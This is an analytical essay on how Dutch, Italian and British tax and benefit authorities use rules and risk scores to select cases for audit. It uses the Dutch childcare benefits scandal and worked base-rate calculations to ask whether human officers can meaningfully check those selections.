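# Why officers may be poorly placed to check the algorithms that select people for audits

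## How cases are selected for checks and what officers are asked to do

Tax and benefit authorities use computer programs to decide which returns and claims a person should look at. These programs, or "selection instruments", may be written rules, decision trees or statistical models. Most cases pass through without anyone reading them. The rest go to an officer, meaning the tax inspector, caseworker or other official who handles a case after selection. Selection instruments make mistakes, and authorities often say the officer will catch them. Whether the officer does depends on what the officer knows about the selection and what the authority has asked the officer to check.

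*Error 404*, a 2023 article on tax enforcement and the EU's AI Act, reports that public sources alone reveal at least 70 AI systems in the tax administrations of 18 EU member states. These administrations select cases for checks because they process billions of documents a year, far more than their staff could read. They selected cases with ordinary statistics and rules of thumb long before they had AI.

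The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, receives more than 12 million income tax returns a year and has three years to settle them. Its position paper on risk profiling, *Risicoprofilering in handhavingsbeleid*, argues against choosing which returns to check only at random. Random samples show that some people struggle with the deductions for a home in the year they buy it. Random checks would reach only some of those buyers and leave more wrong returns uncorrected. The Belastingdienst still draws random samples to keep a view of the whole population and avoid tunnel vision. This is a strong argument about yield, but selecting by risk means that a buyer who filled in everything correctly is more likely to face questions than a neighbour who claimed nothing. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), a letter to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,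 acknowledges that the tax authority needs automated risk selection to do its work.

### One return, from filing to assessment

When a taxpayer who bought a first home last year files a return deducting the mortgage interest, a program compares the return with data the Belastingdienst already holds, such as wage, pension and benefit data from employers and agencies. The entry *Analysis at the gate (for income tax returns)* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of the algorithms it uses, describes this step. If the figures do not match, the program makes no corrections itself but sends a signal to a specialist, who checks it.

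Every return also goes through the main sorting program, which the Belastingdienst describes in the Algorithm Register's entry *Income tax selection module (selection module IH)*. Tax specialists write the program's rules and review them each year, and the program does not learn from results. If a return meets none of the rules, the system issues an assessment automatically. Otherwise, the program sets the return aside for possible manual handling, which the Dutch call *uitworp* (roughly "ejection"). This output is a flag, the signal that sends a case towards an officer.

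The home buyer's return would probably be selected for a check. Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), an opinion by the law firm that acts as State Advocate, reproduces ten of the many selection rules that the tax and benefit authorities use. One selects first-year deductions of mortgage interest and costs, because people often get these wrong the first time. Others select returns with total deductions that are high relative to income, returns that involve alimony, or returns with healthcare costs spread over many sub-headings. The last rule covers earlier corrections, filing and payment behaviour, fines, PO box addresses, and large numbers of people registered at one address.

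Two of the ten rules establish a fact about the return. One compares an amount with the legal maximum for the taxpayer's age, and the other checks a claimed tax credit for young disabled people against the benefits agency's records. The remaining eight make predictions based on experience with other people's returns or on the taxpayer's own past conduct.

Flagged returns are not always checked, because the rules often flag more than the staff can handle. The Belastingdienst then runs a second automated selection that takes account of the backlog and the available capacity. The tax news service Nextens, reporting on a 2019 audit, gave figures of about 1 million signals of possible errors a year, of which inspectors could examine 350,000. Whether a return is checked therefore depends partly on staffing, so the same return could be checked in one year and not in another.

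If the buyer's return reaches an officer, it comes with a list of the points that need attention. The officer may ask for documents, which the taxpayer is legally required to supply. The officer may also go through the entire return instead of the one deduction, and a self-employed taxpayer may face a full audit of the books. The officer may then raise the assessment, lower it, or accept the return as filed. According to Pels Rijcken, a manual check this year can lead to manual checks in later years.

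Some cases do not follow this route. According to the Algorithm Register, one Dutch program corrects and settles income tax returns automatically, but only when the correction favours the taxpayer. Some returns also reach an officer for reasons that have little to do with predicted risk. In a pilot that began with returns for 2024, the Belastingdienst limits extra review to a random sample, returns it cannot process because of an inconsistency or a large chance of error, and cases that fall under specific points of attention.

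### Rules, trees and learned scores

Whether an officer can understand a flag depends a good deal on the kind of tool that produced it. A hand-written rule is easy to understand because anyone can read it and see whether a return meets it. A decision tree links several such tests, and the result of each determines which comes next. A public body described the tree it uses for subsidies as "if this, then that" in its reply to *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, a questionnaire from the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). An officer can follow the path a case took through a short tree.

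Developers train a learned model on past cases with known outcomes, and the training determines which combinations of data the model associates with errors. The Belastingdienst uses one for small and medium-sized businesses that ask for VAT back, and describes it in the Algorithm Register's entry *Signal model office test OB (OBN)*. About 2.6 million returns a year request such refunds. The model gives each return in its target group a risk score, a number used to rank cases by the predicted chance of an error, its predicted size or, as here, both. Returns with a high score go to an officer. A set of fixed rules runs alongside the model and can also send a return to an officer.

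A score that combines the chance of an error with its amount can mislead anyone who reads it as a probability. The register entry gives no formula, but if the model multiplies the two, a return with a 10% chance of a €20,000 error would score the same as one with a 50% chance of a €4,000 error. An officer who opens the first return will most likely find nothing wrong, even though the model worked as designed. The training data include earlier manual assessments, so officers now check the output of a model that learned from what officers found before.

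Not every score comes from a learned model. Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes an instrument the Belastingdienst has for VAT carousel fraud, a scheme in which traders pass goods around in a circle to pocket the tax. This instrument computes its score from hand-written rules. An officer cannot tell from the score alone whether it came from rules or a learned model.

Both rules and scores can amount to profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), from the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats the word as neutral and says that whether a rule is profiling depends on its purpose. A rule that selects returns with an amount above a certain level is profiling if it exists because people with such amounts tend to carry certain risks, but not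 if it exists because the law sets a different rate from that level. An instrument that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the people behind the other 99%, as low risk.

The Belastingdienst and its legal adviser, Pels Rijcken, have disagreed about how to classify rule-based instruments. In its position paper, the Belastingdienst describes these instruments as free of prediction, but its example is a rule about the size of a deduction, chosen because samples and experience show more errors there. Pels Rijcken counted eight of the ten sample rules as profiling, including rules of this type. Pels Rijcken's view is more convincing, because a hand-written rule can be as much a guess about a person as a statistical score is, even though the rule is easier to read.

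*The Automation of Tax Controls in Italy* (Consolo and Hassan, 2024) describes Ve.R.A., a tool that uses both approaches. The Italian Revenue Agency built it to analyse taxpayers' risk across the databases available to the agency. Its deterministic models reconstruct a person's assets and money flows and look for discrepancies, for instance between declared income and consumption. Its probabilistic models learn from earlier audits and give each taxpayer a "fiscal risk score". From the limited official information, Consolo and Hassan conclude that the score will not trigger an assessment by itself. It helps the agency concentrate on high-risk taxpayers and leave the others alone. The agency keeps the details secret, arguing that disclosure would make its controls less effective.

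In law, such a score can fairly be described as "only prioritising" cases, but in practice it also affects whose mistakes get corrected. If two taxpayers make the same mistake and the score puts only one of them in front of an officer, that one is more likely to get a correction, while the other's return may go through as filed.

### Two jobs with one name

"Human review" of a flagged case can mean judging whether the return is correct or whether the selection was justified. These two tasks require different knowledge.

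To judge the home buyer's return, the officer asks for the annual mortgage statement, compares the figures and applies the tax rules, none of which requires knowing why the return was selected. To judge the selection, the officer has to know which rule the return met, what experience the rule is based on, whether that experience still holds, and whether the rule distinguishes unfairly between groups of people. With a readable rule and a list of points, the officer can do part of this, such as confirming that this really was a first-year deduction. If the officer has only a score, there is nothing to compare the file with. In the VAT case, the officer can use the invoices to check whether the refund is right, but not to find out why the model ranked it high.

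The two judgments can also differ. If the buyer's return turns out to be correct, the officer has found a wrong flag (a flag on a correct return or claim). That doesn't make the rule a bad one, since any rule that catches errors will also catch some correct returns, and how many depends on how common errors are. It is more worrying when a bad rule flags a return that does contain an error. Suppose an instrument selects a taxpayer because of a PO box address, and the officer, reading the whole return, finds an overstated deduction for gifts. The correction is sound, but it makes the selection look like a success even though the PO box had nothing to do with the error. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that a full check can change an assessment on points that played no part in the selection. An officer who judges only returns cannot notice when this happens.

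The Belastingdienst mostly describes the first job when it presents the officer as a safeguard. In the register entry on the VAT model, an employee assesses whether the return is correct before any correction is made. In the entry on data matching, the Belastingdienst names the risk that a wrong flag brings unjustified scrutiny or delay, and lists as one remedy that a specialist always checks the possible error. That remedy works if the specialist can dismiss a wrong flag using information already on file, but if the specialist has to write to the taxpayer first, the check itself subjects the taxpayer to unjustified scrutiny.

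There is a good reason for having the officer there even so. A profile applies a general assumption to an individual, and nobody has yet established that it is true of that individual. An officer who looks up the facts can establish it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens relied on this in 2024, when it reasoned that manual handling removes the risk of a profiling rule because the officer at least checks whether the assumption holds in the case at hand. It made an exception for officers who do not know precisely how the rule or algorithm works. (EU law also restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, which gives authorities a legal reason to point to the officer.)

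In 2024, the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised that the person who intervenes must be able to judge whether the selection was justified. The Belastingdienst adopted that wording almost word for word, but the regulator objected in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, an annex to its 2026 letter, that the definition relied too heavily on this one question. It now stresses that the officer must be competent to take the final decision, with training, all the relevant data and the power to change the outcome. The officer must still understand the instrument, but only "in outline". This is a more realistic demand, and it puts more emphasis on judging the return.

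An information asymmetry exists when one party lacks information relevant to a decision that another party has. For example, the people who build an instrument may know what drives a score while the officer who receives the case does not. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. It can lead an officer to follow a flag that is wrong, or to work through the listed points and miss an error that no rule covers. The Italian data protection authority saw this danger in Ve.R.A. before the system went beyond testing. The ministry's decree and the agency's impact assessment both promised that human intervention was "always guaranteed". According to Consolo and Hassan, the authority replied that officers might "find it more prudent not to oppose the system's results", which would make the guarantee meaningless, and it required the agency to train them.

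The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, is still working out whether its selections are justified, so an officer working from one return can hardly be expected to vouch for the rule that selected it. *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), its project plan, lists 102 selection instruments. The Belastingdienst has undertaken to test them all against the law, along with the manual handling that follows selection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged this because it had serious concerns about whether the Belastingdienst could show that its selection criteria were objectively justified. The Belastingdienst aims to finish testing the instruments with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to make repairs after that.

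## What officers are not told about a risk score

Officers can question a selection only if they know the reason for it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officers received files with a high risk score but no explanation for it. They lacked this information for several reasons, some of which would have been much easier to fix than others.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so a parent whose claim contained an error may have to repay a large sum. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), ran the scheme. From 2011, political choices pushed the division towards fighting fraud. This pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected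 benefits in their names.

In 2013 the division introduced its risk classification model, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes in its investigation report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Staff trained the model on past applications that counted as correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. An application's total was its risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1. One employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officers. The division said that officers checked, in principle, every application above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below it. Its director said the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later.

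One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though the director said it could not produce a high score by itself. Nationality was a poor substitute for the legal test. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality can qualify for the benefit, as can a parent from outside the EU with a valid residence permit, but the model had no indicator for registration or residence permits. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was discriminatory, because one that included residence would have predicted entitlement more accurately. It did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) differed mainly on the law, calling the model racial profiling on the ground that nationality is part of ethnicity.

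The officer reviewing a high-scoring claim could not see which indicators had produced the score. The Belastingdienst told the regulator in writing that the employee handling a case "does not know why the system selects" it. The officer could read what the applicant had entered or contact the applicant. Meanwhile, the division could withhold the payment and usually asked for documents. If the officer approved the claim, the division paid it with any arrears.

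Many families fared much worse. According to Amnesty International, officers could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything and stop future benefits. Parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its own costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the authority added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether it was true, and the parent could then not repay in instalments.

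Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. *Error 404* puts the average repayment at €35,000 and the highest at €250,000, and reports that the authorities took some children from their parents. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and by June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, told parliament that she endorsed the regulator's conclusions. According to the IT news site Computable, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

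Staff also discriminated without any score from the model when they chose groups to investigate by nationality. Amnesty International recounts that after a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the division's own quick scan in that case found no link between nationality and abuse.

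### Whether anyone reviewed the cases

The sources conflict on whether officers reviewed the selected applications. *Error 404*, by the tax law researcher David Hadwick, describes a model that could stop allowances and demand repayment "without any human input". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officers assessed the selected applications by hand, so it did not treat the model as making solely automated decisions, which EU law restricts. Amnesty International, which draws on the regulator's report and the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee of inquiry, also says that officers reviewed high-risk applications and could label the applicant a fraudster.

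The regulator's account is more reliable here because its investigators visited the division twice, took statements from staff, examined the systems and obtained eight scorecards. The investigators also contradict Hadwick's claim that the model targeted people with dual nationality. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, although the division unlawfully kept records of second nationalities.

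Hadwick's version may owe something to the steps that ran without a person. The system approved low-risk applications automatically, and the authority added the second label by default above the €3,000 threshold. Amnesty International also describes the suspension of payments as the immediate effect of selection, which would mean that a family could lose income before an officer had judged anything. (The regulator wrote more cautiously that a high score could delay payment.)

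The authority had the human reviewers that critics say it lacked, and they did not prevent the harm. This weakens the case for relying on human review. Suppose a Polish mother's application arrives with a risk score of 0.9. The officer can confirm that she has registered with a municipality and is entitled to the benefit. But the officer cannot discover that her nationality helped get her file selected for review, and so has no reason to object to the model.

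Even the authority's leadership gave a wrong account of the model, so an officer who saw only a file and a risk score had little chance of knowing better. In July 2017 the Belastingdienst told the regulator that it did not use nationality as a criterion for extra checks on these applicants. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division conceded that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

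### Why the reasons go missing

Amnesty International calls the childcare model a black box, a system whose workings its users cannot see. That fairly describes what officers experienced, but the scorecard itself was a list of indicators and points simple enough for a person to read. The officer's screen left out the reasons for each score. Without them, the officer cannot tell what to check first and has to ask the parent for everything or guess. This is probably the easiest kind of ignorance to fix. The division could have programmed the system to show the indicators that added most to each score, much as the tax authority gives officers a list of points with a flagged income tax return.

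Other models produce less readable results. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) explains that machine learning adjusts a model until it does well on a numerical target, and that the patterns it finds may not match anything a person would recognise as a reason. The problem is worst with deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation. An officer given a score from such a model cannot tell which facts made it high, or whether changing one of them would lower it.

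Officers may have to explain such scores anyway. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, considers an officer at HMRC, the British tax authority, who has to justify a black-box decision. The officer works backwards from the output to a logic that could have produced it. This explanation reflects the officer's own understanding and may be wrong about the model.

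An authority can make risk scores easier to explain by choosing a simpler model or adding an explanation tool. One such tool, LIME, makes small changes to the data in a case, observes how the output moves and estimates which inputs mattered most. Kuźniacki and Hadwick (2023) recommend explainable AI (XAI) tools of this kind in *(Non)Natural Born Killers of XAI in Tax Law*, but admit that the tools make errors. They add that tax authorities' risk-scoring systems are often relatively simple, with a limited number of variables that an officer could understand, so complexity may often be a poor reason for leaving a score unexplained.

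An officer with a full list of indicators would still not know why each one was there. The benefits division had not documented the model's training before March 2016. The Belastingdienst said that the model had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the regulator could not verify this. The indicator disappeared from the model in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The Belastingdienst attributed the change to better public information and an improved application form. An officer who handled a file in the summer of 2018 could not have known whether the past pattern behind the indicator still held, so they could not judge whether the selection was justified.

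Changing the screen does not help when nobody wrote the reason down. Someone has to reconstruct it, or test the rule on new cases and drop it if it fails. That takes data and staff time, and an officer cannot do it from one file. (The regulator has raised similar doubts about the tax authority's current selection criteria.)

Officers may also be unable to check the data that go into the score. HMRC's Connect system, which it developed in 2010 with the defence company BAE Systems, compares what taxpayers declare with data from other sources and looks for hidden links between people and organisations. Nathwani cites unverified reports that it holds 55 billion items, from land registry entries to flight records and social media. If a flag depends on a link between a taxpayer and a company, the officer may see the link but not know whether it is real. It could be out of date or belong to someone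 with the same name. The officer needs to know where each item came from and when, and how to query it with the supplier. Sometimes the quickest check is to ask the taxpayer, which puts the work on someone who may have done nothing wrong.

A learned model also takes past verdicts as inputs. The childcare model gave an application a higher score the more it resembled applications marked as incorrect in the training data. If some of those verdicts were wrong, the officer reading a new file had no way to find out. To fix this, the authority would have to re-examine a sample of the old cases.

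Finally, an authority may be able to show officers why a taxpayer was selected but choose not to, for fear that the reason will reach people who want to evade checks. The officer then cannot explain why the instrument picked this taxpayer and not a neighbour with a similar return. The authority could change this without new technology by deciding to give officers access.

### Who knows more than whom

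Several information asymmetries are at work in a flagged case, and curing one can leave the others untouched.

The authority knows more than the taxpayer about how selection works. Hadwick's *Breaking the Fiscal Omerta* reviewed 18 EU member states whose tax authorities use machine learning and found that only four had a law mentioning any of the systems. Taxpayers who ask for details can be refused, and he argues that this continues even in court. The Dutch Algorithm Register gives more information than most of those laws, but a general description of a program does not explain why it selected a particular return.

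The people who build a risk model know more about it than the officers who use it. In the childcare case, officers had only the scores and not the scorecards held by the people who trained the model. Publishing more information for taxpayers would not necessarily have changed this, because an officer needs to know why the particular file under review received its score.

The officer may also have information that the model lacks. A childcare officer could telephone a parent, read a contract or look up residence facts that no indicator captured. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues point out that working with numerical data shifts attention to what people can measure and away from the more qualitative parts of a decision. The officer's ability to examine those parts is the best reason for having one, but it only corrects individual files. If the officer clears the Polish mother, the model will still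 score the next parent like her in the same way unless the finding gets back to the builders.

Taxpayers also still know things about their own affairs that the authority does not. An authority can know a parent's income, address and family ties without knowing whether a missing signature was an oversight. Kuźniacki and Hadwick go too far when they write that, given how much data authorities now hold, this older asymmetry increasingly looks like "a distant myth".

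### Whether secrecy has to include the officer

The argument for secrecy is that if taxpayers know an instrument flags deductions above a certain amount, some will claim just below it. Secrecy also has legal support, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets member states restrict people's access to information to protect public interests such as taxation and related inspections. Nathwani wants enforceable safeguards for taxpayers, including rules on how HMRC determines their risk levels, but accepts that security and the public interest may justify limiting what HMRC discloses.

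Hadwick thinks the fear that disclosure would help people evade tax is illegitimate. He argues that risk indicators concern objective characteristics, and that a taxpayer cannot change them all without the authority noticing. A sudden drop in revenue, for example, would raise a flag. Most countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, have dozens of types of indicator, sometimes a hundred, and update them continuously, so he argues that getting around them all would cost more than paying the tax. Even if the authority disclosed every indicator in its risk-scoring model, he says, other algorithms would still catch evasion. He and Kuźniacki also argue that secrecy is unfair because experienced advisers have already worked out many of the red flags, so it mainly hurts people who cannot afford such advisers.

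How well this works depends on the indicator. A family cannot easily move house to lower its risk score, and nobody can change nationality to do so. But a taxpayer chooses what to deduct, and can adjust the amount to stay under a known threshold without changing anything else. Organised fraudsters can adapt even more easily, since they can set up new companies to fit whatever profile looks safe.

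Kuźniacki and Hadwick point to France and Belgium, where published rules name some of the tools the tax authorities use. The French rules also name the data sources. Kuźniacki and Hadwick take this as proof that openness does not harm enforcement. It is decent evidence for publishing that kind of information, but it offers little support for publishing thresholds or the weight of each indicator, which the rules do not disclose.

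Hadwick argues more convincingly that secrecy shields authorities from outside checks. He believes that the childcare scandal would not have happened if the courts or the regulator had known about the discriminatory indicator. The wrong answer that the regulator received in 2017 partly supports him. But knowing about the indicator would not have changed the rule that a missing signature could cost a family its entire childcare benefit, or stopped staff from searching by nationality. Pressure for outside scrutiny has continued. Amnesty International (2026) has assessed government risk profiling against international human rights standards, using examples from Denmark, France and the Netherlands. It offers arguments against the practice that it hopes both civil servants and judges will use.

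Kuźniacki and Hadwick propose a sensible compromise in which different people are told different amounts. A court would see the training data and the weight of each indicator, while the taxpayer would get an explanation of why the system reached one outcome and not another. They leave out the officer, who has to deal with the case long before it reaches a judge.

The argument for secrecy towards taxpayers does not require secrecy towards officers. Officers already handle confidential tax data, and the benefits division told the regulator that its employees had a duty of confidentiality. Section 88(5) of Germany's tax code forbids publishing details of risk management systems insofar as publication could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Hadwick describes this as a rule that risk indicators "should never be made public", which omits the condition. Either way, the rule concerns publication,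 which does not include showing an officer the reason for a flag.

Telling officers more about a score still carries risks. An officer might leak or sell a threshold, and the more people who know it, the harder the leak is to trace. A reason that an officer writes in the case file may also reach the taxpayer if the dispute goes to court. These risks justify logging who looks up what, and perhaps showing officers the main indicators without the exact cut-offs, but they do not justify sending a score with no explanation. An officer who knows that a flag concerns the distance to the childcare centre can ask the parent for the one document that would settle the question, without revealing how the model weighs distance. An authority may also withhold a score so that it does not sway the officer, but that reason is unrelated to evasion.

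## What a score says about one case and why experience misleads

An officer who can see a risk score and the reasons behind it still has to judge how likely it is that the return is wrong. The score usually isn't that probability, though it seems to be. The probability also depends on how common errors are among all returns, most of which no officer ever opens.

### From a detection rate to a single return

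The calculation needs three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all returns that contain an error before any selection. The detection rate, s, is the share of those wrong returns that the selection instrument flags. The wrong-flag rate, f, is the share of correct returns that it flags as well. Out of N returns, Nb contain an error, and the instrument flags sNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are correct, and it flags fN(1 − b) of those. Precision, the share of flagged returns that really contain an error, is the number of right flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels out:

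precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

In an invented example, 2% of 100,000 returns contain an error. The instrument flags 70% of the returns with errors and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 93,100 | 93,700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,400 out of 6,300, or 22%. Almost four in five flagged returns are correct, because correct returns outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and even a small share of them is a large number.

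Doing the same calculation in odds separates the effect of the algorithm's accuracy from the effect of how common errors are. The algorithm flags 70% of wrong returns and 5% of correct ones, so a wrong return is 14 times as likely to be flagged. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. The odds that a return is wrong start at 1 to 49, and a flag multiplies them by 14, giving 14 to 49, which is again a probability of 22%. For a flagged return to be as likely wrong as right, the ratio would have to be 49. If the algorithm still flagged 70% of wrong returns, it would have to flag only about 1.4% of correct ones instead of 5%.

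A precision of 22% can still be useful to the authority. Officers who picked returns at random would open 50 to find one error, and with the flags they open four or five. For an officer judging a single return, though, the flag is fairly weak evidence of an error.

The same instrument would have a precision of 61% if 10% of returns contained errors, and less than 7% if only 0.5% did. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this calculation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 17.3% of defendants later committed a violent offence, as did 47% of those the tool marked as high risk. The projected figure for the high-risk group is 18% at a base rate of 5%, and 8% at a base rate of 2%. These projections assume that the likelihood ratio stays at 4.3 in other populations, which it may not. Even so, an officer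 who moves to a tax with fewer errors should trust the same kind of flag less.

Even a score that doesn't depend on the size of an error can differ from the probability of an error. Suppose the developers trained a model on equal numbers of wrong and correct returns, to give it enough examples of errors. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of an error are 9 to 1 in that mix. Among real returns, where correct ones are 49 times as common as wrong ones, the odds are 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. Developers can convert the score before it reaches the officer, but the officer cannot tell from the number whether they did.

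### Reading the number backwards

An officer who hears that an instrument "catches 70% of errors" may conclude that a flagged return is 70% likely to be wrong. This mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, confuses the chance of a flag given an error with the chance of an error given a flag. In the example, it more than triples the true figure. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed their fellow psychologists making the same mistake in 1955.

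The evidence comes from doctors, judges and financial auditors, not from tax inspectors or caseworkers. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone with a positive result has a 2% chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95%.

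Judges did better on a similar problem. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how likely it was that carelessness caused a barrel to fall from a warehouse hoist and injure a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. From these rates, the chance of carelessness is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose the range above 75%.

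Financial auditors are probably the closest match to tax inspectors. *Auditors' Use of Base Rate Evidence* (Karayan, Burrowes and Hulme, 2014) describes a 1981 experiment by Joyce and Biddle on management fraud. The auditors were given a base rate of 1% or 19% and a test that caught 80% of frauds, with false alarms in 4% or 20% of honest cases. By the formula above, the probability that a flagged case is fraud ranges from 4% to 82%. The auditors' estimates moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Joyce and Biddle thought that auditors did better than the students in psychology experiments, but Holt later attributed the difference to the wording of Joyce and Biddle's problems. Karayan and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 50 auditors and found only a weak effect, in one of two tasks. Auditors in these experiments seem to have neglected base rates partly rather than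 completely.

In an experiment with 150 auditors, Kochetova-Kozloski, Messier and Eilifsen (2011), in *Improving Auditors' Fraud Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, found that auditors came closer to the correct answer when they made judgments in frequencies, or counts, rather than probabilities. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, report that frequencies helped especially when the base rate of fraud was 1%. A tax authority could also spare officers the calculation by telling them that about 22 of every 100 returns with this flag contain an error. This would take almost no effort, provided the authority knows the figure.

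Teaching officers the formula may help less. Morgan and colleagues also gave their practitioners realistic cases, and the errors there mostly began with the practitioners' estimates before any test. They gave a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain a 20% chance of a urinary tract infection, when the evidence supported at most 1%. After a positive culture, they raised their estimate by about the right factor and arrived at 80%, when the evidence supported at most 8.3%. An officer who handles only flagged returns could similarly think errors are much more common than they are.

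The officer's starting estimate hardly matters if a mortgage statement settles the question. It matters when the facts leave room for judgment, such as whether a car journey was for business. An officer who starts from 70% may take a vague answer as evasion, while one who starts from 22% would ask again.

Unrepresentative training data can add to the problem. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people use an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. One version of the tool had been trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Users of that version became worse at judging when to rely on it, and its bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. Because the study was small and its participants had no medical training, it gives little indication of how strong the effect would be in officers.

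Experience can also make auditors less suspicious. Researchers who tested whether auditors could detect deception told the Illinois News Bureau that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none. They think very experienced auditors subconsciously try to avoid false alarms, partly because auditors get little reward for suspecting fraud. Tax inspectors work under different incentives, so experience may not affect them in the same way.

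### What officers can learn from their own cases

Casework ought to correct some of this. An officer who finishes 200 flagged returns and finds errors in 44 of them (22%) has good reason to doubt that a flagged return has a 70% chance of containing an error. Precision is the only quantity in the formula that officers can estimate from flagged cases alone, if they record the results accurately.

But precision alone cannot show whether the selection works. If 22% of all returns contained errors, an instrument that picked returns at random would also have a hit rate of 22%. An officer who opens only flagged returns cannot tell whether the instrument does better than that.

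American data show how misleading a hit rate can be without that comparison. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used those audits to simulate different ways of selecting returns. Random selection led to an adjustment of at least $200 in 47% of cases. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustments raised that to about 64%. (The sample deliberately includes more of some groups, so 47% is not the error rate among all Americans.) An officer who found errors in nearly half of all flagged returns might well think the algorithm was good, even though random selection did as well in this sample.

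Officers also never see the 600 missed errors in the invented example, and a taxpayer who has paid too little is unlikely to complain. But officers do review all 4,900 wrong flags. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes this imbalance in an automated credit-check system, where analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. A tax authority that did the same would find about 30 of the 600 missed errors. Anyone using known mistakes to improve the rules would see thousands of wrong flags and hardly any misses, and would be tempted to keep loosening the rules.

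Officers' results alone cannot show that an instrument catches 70% of errors. To calculate a detection rate, the authority must know the total number of errors, including those in returns that nobody opened. Without a check on unflagged returns, "70% of errors" can only mean 70% of the errors that earlier checks found.

### How effort inflates the hit rate

Even precision becomes unreliable when an audit's result depends on how hard the officer looks. Suppose an officer asks a self-employed taxpayer for every receipt, finds that one for a €40 train ticket is missing, and disallows the cost. The taxpayer did make the journey, so the return was correct, but the record shows an adjustment and the flag looks like a success.

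Suppose officers who look hard find something to adjust in 30% of the 4,900 correct flagged returns in the example. That adds 1,470 adjustments to the 1,400 real errors. The apparent hit rate rises from 22% to about 46%, and more than half of the recorded successes come from correct returns. An officer who relied on that record would trust the next flag too much.

The same hard look would also find something to adjust in 30% of the correct unflagged returns. With the 600 real errors included, the hit rate among unflagged returns would be about 30%. A flagged return is actually about 35 times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one, but it would be only one and a half times as likely to lead to an adjustment. Hard looks therefore make the instrument seem better to officers who see only flagged cases, but would make it seem much worse to anyone who compared both groups.

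The 30% is invented, and the real figure is hard to estimate. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS makes statistical corrections for differences in how thoroughly its auditors look. They also counted adjustments below $200 as no change, which removes trivial findings but not a large deduction disallowed because a document is missing.

Too little effort in an audit also distorts the record. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) caution in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that even the thorough random audits understate evasion by people with higher incomes. When an audit misses a well-hidden error, the return is recorded as correct. If officers look hardest at the returns with the highest scores, they will make more adjustments to them even when the model ranks returns no better than chance.

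### When the record trains the next model

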